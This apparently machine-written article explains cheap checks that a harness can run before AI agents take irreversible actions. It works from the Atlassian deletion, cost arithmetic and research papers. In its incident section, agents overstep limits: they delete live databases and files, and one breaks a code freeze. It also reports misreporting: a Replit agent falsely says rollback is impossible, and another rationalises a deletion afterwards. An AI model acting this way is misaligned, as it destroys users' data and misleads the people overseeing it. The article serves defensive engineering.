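# Cheap checks before an AI agent takes an irreversible action

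## What a check before an irreversible action does

A pre-action check is a small program that runs just before another program changes a computer system. It tests whether the assumptions behind the change are true and stops the change if any of them is false. Engineers run such checks before deletions, database migrations and software deployments. The same checks now matter for *agents*, which are AI models that act on a computer system by calling tools such as a shell, a database or a cloud service. They are most useful before a *consequential action*, which is an action that, if wrong, does serious harm that is hard to undo.

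On 5 April 2022 Atlassian, which makes the work-tracking software Jira and the wiki Confluence, deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers in 23 minutes. A site in Atlassian's cloud holds every product that a customer has licensed.

Atlassian accidentally deleted customers' sites while trying to remove an old standalone app called Insight from them. It had bought the app and built its functions into one of the Jira products. According to Atlassian's post-incident review (2022), the team that requested the removal provided the identifiers of the sites instead of the identifiers of the apps. The deletion interface accepted both kinds of identifier and deleted whatever they referred to, without warning whether that was an app or a site. The script ran from 07:38 to 08:01 UTC.

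The engineers had taken precautions, but these checked the script, and the fault was in the list of identifiers. Colleagues reviewed which interface the script called and how, but not what the identifiers pointed to. A test in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, could not have exposed the error because the identifiers did not exist there. The script then ran in production on 30 sites and removed only the app, as intended. This did not show that the rest of the list was right, because the team had collected those 30 identifiers before the misunderstanding.

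Atlassian's monitoring also raised no alert, because the deletions went through a standard workflow. If the script ran at a steady pace, it had deleted roughly 300 sites by 07:46, when the first customer complained. The company connected the complaints to the script at 08:53. Some customers then waited up to 14 days for their sites, because Atlassian could restore one deleted site but had no tools to restore hundreds. Its first method took about 70 steps and 48 hours per batch. The backups were good, and Atlassian puts the final loss at no more than five minutes of data. The deletion was technically reversible, but reversing it took more time and work than anyone would have accepted in advance.

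One line of Python at the top of the script would have prevented it:

```python
if any(object_type(i) != "app" for i in ids): raise SystemExit("not an app: nothing deleted")
```

Here `ids` stands for the list, and `object_type` for a lookup of what kind of thing an identifier names. The line requires evidence that each item is an app, which is safer than searching for sites to reject. Atlassian's full resource identifiers include an object type, according to its guide *Understanding ARIs in Teamwork Graph*, and Atlassian's *How to get rule scope ARIs* gives the form for a Jira site as `ari:cloud:jira::site/<cloud_id>`. But the bare site ID at the end of that string is just letters and digits, so a filter that searched for the word "site" would have let a list of bare IDs through.

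The type check would not have caught every mistake that morning. TechRadar's *Atlassian reveals more on huge outage* quotes the company's chief technology officer, Sri Viswanath, explaining that the script could either mark things for deletion or delete them permanently, and that it ran in the wrong mode. A second line of code could have checked the mode. Atlassian's remedies mostly aimed to limit the harm from a wrong deletion. In a follow-up, Atlassian reported that fewer of its services could now delete sites. A November update from Atlassian (2022) announced that sites would be suspended for 14 days before deletion, during which their administrators can ask for them to be restored.

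### The terms, applied to the deletion

An *invariant* is a statement about a system that should always be true, such as "every paying customer has a site". A *precondition* is a statement that must be true just before a particular action for it to be safe, such as "every identifier in this list names an installation of Insight". At 07:37 the invariant held but the precondition was false, so someone who checked only the system's health before starting the script would have found nothing wrong.

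A *probe* is an operation that a person or program runs to learn whether an invariant or precondition holds. In the example, it is the lookup of each identifier's type. A *tripwire* is a check whose failure automatically stops or restricts the action that was about to run. Without that automatic link, a failed probe is only logged. (In AI safety, "tripwire" can also mean a test that shuts down a whole system, or a capability threshold in a company's policy.) The *gate* is the rule that turns check results into a decision to proceed, narrow the action, ask a person or stop. The gate in the Python line is about as crude as possible, because a single bad identifier stops the whole run. A gate that narrowed the action would have dropped everything that was not an app and continued with what remained. In this case that was an empty list, which would probably have made somebody ask questions.

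A check can fail in two ways. A *miss* is a harmful action that the check lets through, and the *miss rate* is the share of harmful actions it lets through. The type check would miss a list of identifiers for another app that customers still needed, because those are apps too. A *false alarm* is a sound action that the check stops, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound actions it stops. If the lookup returned nothing for a genuine Insight installation, perhaps because its record was incomplete, the type check would stop a sound removal.

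Some checks let their builder trade false alarms against misses. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) describes a system in which a model that reads images and text judges each state-changing step and answers yes or no. The system blocks the step when the probability of "no" reaches a threshold, so lowering the threshold produces more false alarms and fewer misses. A lookup of an identifier's type has no threshold to adjust, and its errors come from gaps in the records or from a badly chosen precondition.

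The last term is *silent failure*, an action that has the wrong effect but reports success. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) contrasts it with a clean failure, where the action does not take effect and the agent learns this and can try again. The paper's example is an instruction to replace lines 40 to 52 of a file that has since shifted by one line. The edit overwrites the wrong lines and raises no error. In Althoubi's tests on Python files, edits addressed by line number silently corrupted 99.1% of the files after a one-line shift. Edits that quoted the exact code to be replaced never did, provided the program applying them refused ambiguous matches. Each of Atlassian's 883 deletions was also a silent failure, since the call did what the interface was built to do but had the wrong effect.

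### Before, during and after the action

A check can also run during or after the action. A monitor on a long-running script can stop the script partway and limit the damage, but it cannot save the first target, and it needs a sign of trouble to react to. At Atlassian, the first site disappeared shortly after 07:38, and the only sign of trouble in the next 23 minutes came from customers.

Checks after the action compare the new state of the system with the intended one. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), each tool has a matching verifier that reads the system and returns true, false or unknown. The third answer is necessary because some systems are slow to show a change that has already happened. The verifier only reads, so the agent can run it repeatedly without side effects. This is a good way to decide whether to retry a call, but it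 depends heavily on the choice of condition. The obvious condition for Atlassian's script, "Insight is no longer installed on this site", would have been true for every deleted site, since nothing was installed there any more. A better condition would have detected the error, but only after the site had been deleted.

Only a check before the action can leave the system untouched. Althoubi argues for checking early because a refused action wastes a step and the agent can try again, while a silent failure corrupts the system without producing the error report that would start an automatic rollback. This argument is persuasive for edits and most deletions. It is weaker when delay is itself harmful, as with an urgent security fix, because a false alarm then does much more harm than wasting a step.

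A check that runs before an action has only the facts available at that time, so it can only predict the action's effect. Those facts can also change before the action runs.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, separates checks on a complete plan, checks on each action just before it runs, and analysis after the task is over. It calls the checks on single actions "runtime" checks, though by the definitions above they still happen before the action. The advantage of checking a complete plan is that nothing has run yet. The verifier in *Prefix Executability* (2026), for instance, rejects a plan if a step uses a value that no earlier step has produced, or calls a tool before its prerequisites are in place. But many agents choose each step only after seeing the result of the last one, so there is no complete plan to check, and the check has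 to work on one action at a time.

### Where the idea comes from

Preconditions began as a tool for proving programs correct. In 1969 Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* described the "preconditions of successful use" of a program and introduced the notation P {Q} R, which means that if P is true before program Q starts, R will be true when Q completes. Hoare credited the approach largely to Robert Floyd, and *How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021) traces it back to a 1949 paper by Alan Turing. Hoare's rule for loops relies on an invariant in the sense used above, a statement that stays true however many times the loop repeats. These statements were meant to be proved in advance, for every possible input. Programmers also began to test them while the program ran, by writing assertions into the code. *A Practical Approach to Programming With Assertions* (Rosenblum,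 1995) considered assertions a potentially powerful way to detect faults and noted how few people used them. The programming language Eiffel made preconditions and postconditions part of a routine's "contract", and *Runtime consistency checking* points out that such conditions must be free of side effects, a restriction that also applies to most probes. Since about 2001 a research field called runtime verification has monitored single executions of a system against a formal specification. It gives up checking every possible execution so that its methods can work on large systems. Languages for writing agent checks, such as AgentSpec, continue that work.

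### How an agent proposes an action and a harness carries it out

No AI was involved in Atlassian's deletion, but agents have since deleted data that nobody wanted deleted. A check is practical for an agent because the model can only produce output, and other software has to act on that output before anything is deleted.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes how the company's Claude models use tools. A developer's program sends the model a task and a list of tools, with the arguments each tool takes. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool and fills in the arguments. The program runs the operation and sends back the result, and the model then makes another request or finishes. The ordinary software that receives these requests and carries them out is the *harness*. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), however, finds no settled definition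 of the term and applies it to the whole layer around the model. De Macedo's *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) sets stricter conditions, including at least one control mechanism that works whether or not the model follows instructions.

That condition separates a check from an instruction. Suppose an agent doing Atlassian's job had proposed calling a deletion tool with the 883 site identifiers. An instruction in the prompt never to delete sites might or might not have prevented this. But the harness receives the proposed call as data before running it, so it can look up each identifier, find that none is an app, and return that finding to the model instead of a success message. The model can then correct the list or ask for help before any site is deleted.

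Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers. A check in the developer's harness usually comes too late for these, because the operation has finished by the time the developer's program receives the response.

*Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) includes a small test of such a rule. When the agent tried to write data before completing a required verification, the harness intercepted the call and replaced it with a request to verify. Unauthorised writes occurred in four of 93 runs (4.3%) without the rule and in none of 96 with it. Because the rule makes such writes impossible, its side effects are more informative than the zero. The share of tasks completed did not fall (46% without the rule, 49% with it), but the cost per task rose from about 0.9 cents to 2.2.

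Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, bring Hoare's preconditions to tool calls directly. Let *a* be a proposed action and *s* the state of the system just before it runs. The action takes certain statements for granted, φ(*a*), and a read-only probe ψ tests each statement *p* against the state. The faults in the action are the statements that turn out false:

$$H(a, s) = \{\, p \mid p \in \varphi(a),\ \psi(p, s) = \text{false} \,\}$$

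If the check finds no false assumptions, the action may proceed. In 4,398 recorded runs of a coding agent, Shan and colleagues found that 9,595 of 120,801 tool calls had at least one false assumption. Most involved a file or Python module that did not exist. Their checker works out the assumptions by parsing the proposed command, without a second AI model, and takes a median of 1.5 milliseconds. On 2,508 actions that experts had labelled, 94% of its alarms were correct, and the paper's combined accuracy score implies that it caught about 72% of the faulty calls.

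Those figures show that checks of this kind can be fast and fairly precise. They are weaker evidence that the checks prevent disasters, because a command that names a missing file usually fails with an error anyway, so the main saving is the agent's time. Atlassian's script would have passed a check built only from what a call needs in order to run, because the site identifiers were real and the interface accepted them. Althoubi likewise says that such a check tests whether an action can be carried out as written, but has no information about whether it is the right action. The type check stops the deletion because it includes a fact about the purpose of the job, that the things to remove were apps. The deletion call didn't record that purpose. One team knew it and another team ran the script, so somebody had to write it down as a precondition before the script ran at 07:38.

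## Deciding which actions need a check

Someone has to write down every precondition, and an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one session, so most calls will have to run without a check. Few of them are dangerous. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls by the company's customers' agents and classed 0.8% as irreversible. That figure is rough because a Claude model classified the calls and could not reliably tell live systems from tests. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where an agent may edit the same file many times.

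### Four questions

Whether an action needs a check depends on the whole call, including its arguments. A delete tool may remove three rows when the call includes a filter and every row when it doesn't. For this reason, *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), a paper on small models that hand some steps to larger ones, assigns risk levels to calls rather than tools.

A call that only reads data can run unchecked if its result stays inside the organisation. For any other call, the questions to ask are whether anyone can undo it, how much it affects, how soon someone would notice an error, and whether the effect leaves the organisation's control.

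People tend to say an action can be undone when it can't. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for exact restoration: a complete record of the earlier state exists, the agent or its operator already has permission to write that state back, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. Their experiments suggest a fourth, that nobody has worked on the same thing since. Restoring a saved copy of a file erased another writer's later edit every time. Dropping a table that an agent had created returned the database exactly to its earlier state, but it also deleted a row that someone had added in the meantime.

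A count query or a dry run, which lists what a command would change without changing it, shows how much an action would affect. That amount can affect whether the action can be undone. Atlassian could restore one deleted site but could not quickly restore 883, so an agent has to consider whether the whole batch can be undone.

How quickly an error needs to be noticed depends mostly on how long the action can be undone. If the backups go back seven days but the accountants don't find the wrong totals until the end of the month, the action was irreversible in practice. Other systems may also have copied the wrong values by then.

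Emails, payments and published files leave the organisation's control, and restoring a backup changes only the organisation's own systems. Waghmare and Sufi treat deliberately sending something to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards.

An action needs a check if nobody can fully undo it or if its effects reach outside the organisation. It also needs one if it changes so much that undoing it would take days, or if an error could go unnoticed for longer than backups are kept. If it is unclear whether any of these conditions applies, the action should be checked.

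This rule can miss high-stakes actions, such as a change to one patient's allergy record, which is small, internal and easy to reverse until a nurse acts on it. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists three factors that determine how closely to watch an agent: the stakes of its actions, their reversibility, and its affordances, or what its design enables it to do. It counts anything that affects a person's health or safety as high-stakes, however many records are involved, and the sorting procedure should do the same. Affordances describe the agent rather than any one action. An agent that keeps memories between sessions and chains tools freely can fail in less obvious ways, which is a reason to check more of its actions.

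The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting agents to tools, lets tool makers provide four hints about a tool: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it reaches outside systems. Each hint defaults to its most pessimistic value. The hints don't cover scale or delay. A server can also label a tool read-only when it deletes files, so the standard requires client software to distrust hints from unknown servers.

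Careful people will still disagree about how reversible an action is. Waghmare and Sufi built a registry that gives each of 536 tools a reversibility class, and Sufi then reviewed a sample with AI assistance. Only 75 of the 148 resulting ratings matched the registry, and 67 were stricter. Much of the disagreement came from unstated assumptions, such as who would do the restoring, so it helps to write the reason beside each rating.

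### Six actions

| Action | Can anyone undo it? | How much does it touch? | When would someone notice an error? | Does it leave the organisation? | Check first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a log file | Nothing to undo | Nothing | Not applicable | No | No |
| Edit one source file under version control | Yes, from the last saved version | One file | At the next test run | No | No |
| Reset a database | Only from a backup | Every row | At once, if people use it | No | Depends on the database |
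| Deploy new software to every server | The code, yes; the data it has written, perhaps not | Every user | Minutes for a crash, weeks for a wrong total | Partly | Yes |
| Email a customer | No | One person | When the customer replies | Yes | Yes |
| Send a payment | Only if the recipient's side cooperates | One sum | When someone reconciles the accounts | Yes | Yes |

Actions that read data can still carry some risk. A database query that begins with SELECT can call a function that writes data, so Waghmare and Sufi advise lowering an action's risk class only when it matches a known safe form, not just because it lacks a dangerous keyword. Reading private mail also becomes risky when the same agent can send messages out, and in that case the check should come before sending.

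For the file edit, version control can restore only what somebody has committed. A harness can protect uncommitted work by copying the file before each edit, which uses almost no resources.

Payments are the clearest case of an action that needs a check. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) ranks twelve classes of agent action and lists wire transfers and settlements as irreversible. Based on the action alone, it rates a fully autonomous read-only agent as less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. That seems right, since a tired person could approve the draft without checking it and send money to the wrong account.

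### The same command in development and production

Whether the database reset needs a check depends on which database it runs on, and the command's text doesn't show that. Prisma, a toolkit that connects programs to databases, has a command called `prisma migrate reset` that wipes all the data in a database. Often, only an address in a settings file determines whether that is a developer's private copy or the production database. A private copy filled with invented records can be restored in about a minute. Resetting the production database could delete every customer's orders, and any placed since the last backup would be lost permanently.

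Some cases fall in between. Sundarani (2026), in *What to Put in Your AGENTS.md*, a guide on Prisma's website, warns that an agent will run experiments on any database whose address it finds, often the development database the whole team shares. Resetting that database wouldn't harm customers, but several colleagues would lose their test data.

A reversibility rating has to cover both the action and its setting. Partnership on AI's example tables mix the two. They list deleting or overwriting data as irreversible and working in a test environment as reversible, so resetting a test database fits both categories.

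Since August 2025, Prisma has required the user's consent before a forced reset if it detects that an AI agent is running the command. Sundarani notes that this applies to every database, even one that the agent created for the task and is about to delete. The check is needed for a production database but is a false alarm for a temporary one. According to Prisma's documentation, the agent should confirm which kind of database it is dealing with, but an agent that has mistaken one database for another may get this wrong too.

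Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites, stores the name of the environment in a small table inside the database, according to a post on its forum, *Alternative proposal to prevent destructive actions on production databases*. Before a destructive task, Rails compares that name with the current environment and stops if the two differ or if the environment is a protected one. If somebody copies the production database to a laptop, the name is copied too and causes a false alarm, but that is safer than running a destructive task on production by mistake.

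Letting the model work out the setting from the files around it would be simpler. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models do this, and gives a database reset as an example of an operation whose safety depends on the setting. Each of its 716 tasks puts a model in a sandboxed software project with a user's request, then examines the commands the model ran and the changes it made. In 241 of the tasks, the request is reasonable in itself, and only something in the workspace, such as a README file, a code comment or a configuration file, shows that carrying it out directly would be unsafe.

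On those 241 tasks, the 13 models did or recommended something harmful in 82.5% of runs, excluding runs in which the model failed at the task or refused without good reason. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate, 63.1%. It also had the lowest rate across all 716 tasks, 54.7%, followed by GPT-5.4 at 63.9%. The other tasks involved either malicious instructions hidden in project files or tempting shortcuts with no attacker. The models did somewhat better on these (70.1% and 68.3%, respectively) than on the tasks where they could have read a warning.

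We can't infer much about ordinary work from these rates, because Hu and colleagues put a trap in every task and used a plain harness without the confirmation prompts or rollback that commercial products may have. The models are also old. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 by 18 February 2026, and newer models may well read warnings better. But a program can look up an environment label every time, in milliseconds.

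### Evidence that failures come from writes

Letting an agent read data without a check assumes that the serious mistakes happen when it changes something. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure whether this is true in *SABER* (unrelated to the benchmark of the same name). They used *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test in which an agent looks up and changes records for simulated customers of an airline or a shop.

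State-changing steps made up only 14 to 18% of all steps. Cuadron and colleagues compared each run with a successful run of the same task and measured the difference in the number of state-changing steps and in the number of other steps. They estimated how each additional step of difference affected the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). An odds ratio of 0.5 means that each additional step of difference halves the odds.

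| Model | Airline: state-changing steps | Airline: other steps | Retail: state-changing steps | Retail: other steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.91 |

(The paper's abstract puts the largest drop in the odds at 92% for the airline and 96% for retail. Its results table, which the figures above follow, has them the other way round.)

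If an agent succeeds on half its tasks, one extra difference in state-changing steps would cut its success rate to 31% at the mildest ratio here and to 4% at the harshest. One extra difference in other steps would cut it only to 45%, even at the harshest ratio.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because most of it follows from how the benchmark scores runs. Yao and colleagues count a task as solved only if the final database is identical to the single correct outcome and the agent has given the customer the required information. Extra lookups don't change the database, but an extra write nearly always does, so a run with the wrong number of writes is almost certain to fail, whichever model produced it. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) makes a related criticism, that this kind of scoring ignores everything about a run except its final state. An agent could open an unrelated customer's order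 history during the run and still get full marks.

Counting steps is also a crude way to find bad ones. It misses a refund to the wrong card, because the number of steps stays the same, and it detects a forgotten refund, which no check before an action could have caught. The odds ratios are therefore weak support for ranking writes above reads. A better argument is that a misreading usually does its damage through a later write or message, and a check at that point can catch the mistake wherever it began.

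Cuadron and colleagues also built a safeguard in which a second model restates each state-changing call in plain words and asks the user to confirm it before it runs. It also reminds the agent of the relevant rules and cuts old conversation that no longer matters. They tested it with three models on the two original sets of tasks and on corrected versions of both. Scores rose in ten of the twelve comparisons, by 1.6 to 19.7 percentage points, and fell by about one point in the other two.

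Confirmation accounted for only part of the improvement. On the corrected airline tasks, Qwen3-Thinking went from 58.0% to 68.7% with confirmation alone, 68.0% with reminders alone, and 78.7% with both. On the retail tasks, either one alone did better than the two together. The user giving confirmation was also another model, whose instructions, by the benchmark's design, allow only one correct outcome. Asking it to approve a refund is therefore close to asking whether the refund is the correct answer. A real customer may be distracted or may have forgotten which card they used, and Cuadron and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users simplify human feedback.

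### When a check pays for itself

Simple arithmetic settles most of the borderline cases that the four questions leave. Let *p* be the chance that the action is wrong and *L* the loss if a wrong action goes through. Without a check, the expected loss is *pL*.

A check costs *c* each time it runs. It catches a share *s* of the wrong actions, so the expected loss from the rest is *p*(1 − *s*)*L*. It also stops a share *f* of the sound actions, which is the false-alarm rate, and each false alarm costs *h* in delay and somebody's attention. Sound actions are a share 1 − *p* of the total. The check is worth running if the expected cost with it is lower than without it:

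$$c + p(1-s)L + (1-p)fh < pL$$

Moving the remaining loss to the other side gives

$$p \cdot s \cdot L > c + (1-p) \cdot f \cdot h$$

Suppose that one action in 200 is wrong (*p* = 0.5%), and that the check catches 80% of wrong actions but also stops 2% of sound ones. Running the check costs one cent, and each false alarm costs $5. If a wrong action would lose $50,000, the check saves an average of 0.005 × 0.8 × $50,000 = $200 each time it runs. Including false alarms, its average cost is $0.01 + 0.995 × 0.02 × $5, or about $0.11. If a wrong action would lose only $1, the check saves less than half a cent on average, so it isn't worth running.

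These figures are invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. With the other values fixed, the check breaks even at a loss of about $27, so it is worthwhile whether a deleted customer database is worth $50,000 or $5 million. For the $50,000 loss, the check would still pay for itself if only one action in 360,000 were wrong. This margin helps because *p* is the hardest number to find. The 54.7% from Hu and colleagues would be a poor estimate of it because all their tasks contained a trap.

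The cost of writing the check and the cost of delays can both change whether the check is worthwhile. If an engineer spends $500 worth of time writing it and it runs 1,000 times, that adds 50 cents to each run and raises the break-even loss to about $150. If a false alarm holds up an urgent security fix, *h* might be thousands of dollars. In the $50,000 example, the check is no longer worthwhile once *h* passes about $10,000.

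The four questions are a way to estimate the loss, *L*. If someone can undo the action, the loss is roughly the effort of undoing it plus any harm done in the meantime. The loss grows with the number of things the action affects and the time before anyone notices. Once the effect has left the organisation, the loss may have no limit.

The formula also shows why irreversibility alone is a bad reason to block an action. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a gate that refuses any state-changing call unless there is a good enough way to undo it. They tested it with six models on the successor to τ-bench, which adds telecom tasks to the airline and retail ones. Average scores rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and task set. Four of the six models gained on airline tasks, but the strongest model, Qwen3.5-27B, fell from 0.38 to 0.17 on retail.

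A plausible reason is that much of a shop agent's proper work is irreversible. In the original τ-bench, a customer can return or exchange a delivered order only once, so a rule against irreversible actions blocks what the customer asked for. A stronger agent also proposes fewer wrong actions, so more of the actions the gate blocks are correct. The scores measure completed tasks, so they would not show any harm that the gate prevented.

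Asking a person about every such action is gentler but still takes a lot of human attention. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded agent runs, none of them under attack, through a gate that requests approval for any call it cannot classify as harmless or fully restorable. The gate would have interrupted someone for 1,904 of the 8,761 calls, more than one in five. A program that looks up a fact can run on all of those calls for about a cent each and involve a person only when the fact is false.

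## Choosing facts that can be verified cheaply

The type lookup that would have protected Atlassian's customers takes almost no effort to run, but someone had to think of it. Many other lookups would have been just as easy but useless. For example, checking that each identifier named something real would not have caught the mistake, because the identifiers on the wrong list were real too.

A fact is worth checking if it is likely to be false when the action is a mistake and true otherwise. One way to find such facts is to imagine that the action has gone wrong in the most damaging way, then ask what must have been false just before it ran. If a database reset wiped out customers' orders, the database was not disposable. If a clean-up script deleted someone's work, at least one path led outside the folder it was meant to clean.

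The check should read the fact from the system it describes, not from the agent or a file the agent has been editing. Suppose an agent has copied the production database's address into the setting for a test database. Rereading the setting would not reveal the mistake, but connecting to that address and reading an environment label stored in the database would.

A program also has to be able to answer the question with yes or no. For example, it can answer "Does the table that this migration drops contain any rows?" with one read-only query, but it can't answer "Is this migration safe?"

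### Seven kinds of fact

Most facts that meet these conditions fall into seven kinds. The table gives order-of-magnitude costs for running each test once. Writing a test usually costs more than running it.

| Kind of fact | Example of a test | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the target | `aws sts get-caller-identity` returns the Amazon cloud account that the current credentials belong to. Compare it with the account named in the task. | Under a second |
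| Existence and type | `test -d exports` succeeds only if `exports` is an existing folder. | A few milliseconds |
| Number of things affected | `git clean -n -d` lists the untracked files and folders that `git clean -f -d` would delete. | Milliseconds to seconds |
| A recent backup that restores | Read the date of the last successful test restore and compare it with a limit. | Under a second, plus the test restores themselves |
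| Permission | `kubectl auth can-i delete deployments` answers yes or no for the current user of a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that runs software. | Under a second |
| Freshness of the agent's information | Compute a file's hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, and compare it with the hash from when the agent last read the file. | Milliseconds |
| Remaining budget | `df` reports the free disk space. Compare it with the size of the table that a migration will copy. | A few milliseconds |

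Identity is the kind of fact people most often take for granted, because many commands act on whatever account, cluster or folder the current settings point to. An identity test has to run in the same shell and with the same credentials as the action, or it may check a different target. File paths need an identity test too. Willison (2025) quotes the command `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`, with which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted most of a user's Mac. The last item, `~/`, is the user's entire home directory, which an existence test would have passed. A test that expanded each path and required it to lie inside the project would have stopped the command.

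Names are poor evidence of ownership. *Cleaning Up After Claude Worktrees* (Owain.Codes, 2026) describes a script that copies a website's database for each worktree, a separate working folder in which an agent develops one feature. A clean-up routine found old copies by a name prefix taken from the main database. After the author renamed the main database, the routine missed the earlier copies, and they piled up on the server. The repaired version tags the databases it owns, checks Git's list of live worktrees and offers a dry run. The faulty test only left unused copies behind, but a routine that relies on name patterns could just as easily delete a database that a colleague made by hand.

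A count is useful only if someone wrote down the expected number beforehand. If an agent learns that a command will delete 50,000 files and only then considers whether that is plausible, it can probably find a reason why it is. The expected number can be rough, since the mistakes worth catching are often wrong by a factor of ten.

The date of the newest backup is easy to read, but it doesn't show that the backup can be restored. A real restore takes too long to run before every action, so a scheduled job should do it and record the result for the check to read. The backup's location also matters, because a copy that the same action would delete offers no protection.

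Whether a credential allows an action and whether a person has approved that particular action are separate facts. `kubectl auth can-i` tests only the first, and an agent with a broad credential will always get a yes. A program can check for approval only if somebody has recorded the approval, or a ban, in a form the program can read.

A budget can be disk space, money, time or the number of steps an agent has left. An agent that reaches its spending limit halfway through a migration may leave half the tables changed. Some harnesses could also limit deletions, but a harness that counts tool calls would count a script that deletes 50,000 files as one call.

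### Six incidents

The best accounts of agents destroying data are first-hand, and several of the others rely on a single post by the person who lost the data.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies, posted on X that an agent had deleted his live database. The agent was running on Replit, a platform for building apps, and Lemkin had told it not to change anything during a code freeze. It then told him that he couldn't roll the deletion back, but the rollback worked when he tried it.

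The same month, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta lost files to Google's coding agent Gemini CLI. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, a command to create a folder failed, and the agent carried on as if the folder existed. Its move commands then overwrote all but one of the files. This fits how move commands commonly work. If the destination isn't an existing folder, they treat it as a new file name, so each file replaces the one before it and only the last survives.

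In the Rootly interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Alexey Grigorev describes losing his production system in early 2026. Grigorev teaches Terraform, a tool that creates and destroys cloud infrastructure and records what it manages in a state file. He was working on a new laptop and, to save money, wanted a second project to share a network and gateway server with his course platform, DataTalks.Club. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude had advised against sharing the setup. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a setup mistake on the laptop, which led the agent to erase the production system instead of cleaning up duplicates. According to a reader's comment on Grigorev's newsletter, alexeyondata, the decisive step came when Claude unpacked an archive containing the old state file, which pointed Terraform at the real infrastructure. The `destroy` command then worked as designed and deleted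 that infrastructure along with its recovery snapshots.

In April 2026 an AI agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, took nine seconds to delete the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports a 30-hour outage, after which the company recovered its data. The founder, Jer Crane, published the agent's explanation that it had deleted a database volume to fix a credential mismatch and that "you never asked me to delete anything". Reports disagree about the credential and the host, so it is hard to say what the agent believed about its target. The explanation can't settle this, because the model wrote it after the event and may have produced a plausible story.

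The July 2026 case involved Prisma, the database toolkit with the reset command. According to the developer's Reddit post, as reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), Claude Opus 5 ran `prisma migrate diff` and gave the production database's address as the shadow database. A shadow database is a scratch copy that Prisma empties and rebuilds to work out what a set of migrations does. Prisma emptied production and began rebuilding it from an outdated folder of migrations. All 22 tables lost their contents, and two disappeared because the old migrations didn't include them. This was a personal project, and the developer could restore most of the data.

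The largest loss of files came in September 2026, after a developer asked Claude Code to refresh a copy of a Windows project. According to Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, the existing script couldn't do this in place, so the agent wrote its own to delete the old copy. That copy contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead somewhere else on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and deleted 48,218 files there in 103 seconds. It also damaged the project's Git history, which SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes as unrecoverable. All of this comes from one Reddit post, which has since been deleted, according to TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*, and nobody has independently confirmed the file count.

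| Incident | What the action took for granted | Test that would have shown it was false | Would a cheap test have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Changes to the live database were allowed | Read a freeze flag before every write | Only if somebody had recorded the freeze as a flag |
| Gemini CLI, July 2025 | The destination was an existing folder | `test -d` or its Windows equivalent before the first move | Yes |
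| Terraform, early 2026 | Everything in the state file was a duplicate | List what `destroy` would remove and search it for the production database | Yes |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Deleting the volume was an acceptable repair | None known | **No**, on the published evidence |
| Prisma, July 2026 | The shadow database was disposable | Connect to it and read its environment label | Yes, if the database had a label |
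| Windows junctions, September 2026 | Every path in the old copy led to the old copy | Resolve each path and compare it with the folder's own location | Yes |

In the PocketOS case, the volume existed and the credential worked. The mistake was deciding to fix a login problem by deleting a volume, and a lookup can't show that a decision is bad. Requiring a person to approve every volume deletion would have stopped this one, but it would also have stopped the sound ones. If the agent turns out to have mistaken a production volume for a test volume, an environment label would have helped, and the row should change.

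Lemkin's case falls in between. The freeze was a fact that a program could have enforced, but Lemkin had put it in instructions that the agent could disregard.

The Prisma case shows why a check can't rely on a command's name. `migrate diff` sounds like a comparison, and a filter for words such as "reset" or "drop" would have let it through. Comparing the shadow address with the production address is a reasonable quick test, but it can miss that both lead to the same database, because a database can have more than one address. Supabase, which hosted this one, provides both direct and pooled connections. The label stored in the database is the same whichever address the agent uses.

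The junctions would have defeated a careless count. The deletion log listed 55,550 files, of which only 7,332 belonged to the old copy. A program that counted files without following junctions would have reported the smaller number and raised no concern, because the deletion script did follow them. A preview has to walk the disk in the same way as the action. Resolving the paths avoids the problem:

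```python
from pathlib import Path
root = Path("old-mirror").resolve()
if any(not p.resolve().is_relative_to(root) for p in root.rglob("*")):
    raise SystemExit("a path leads outside the old mirror: nothing deleted")
```

Here `resolve` turns each path into its true location. The program stops at the first junction that leads out of the folder. Checking a folder of this size should take only seconds, even if it contains no junctions.

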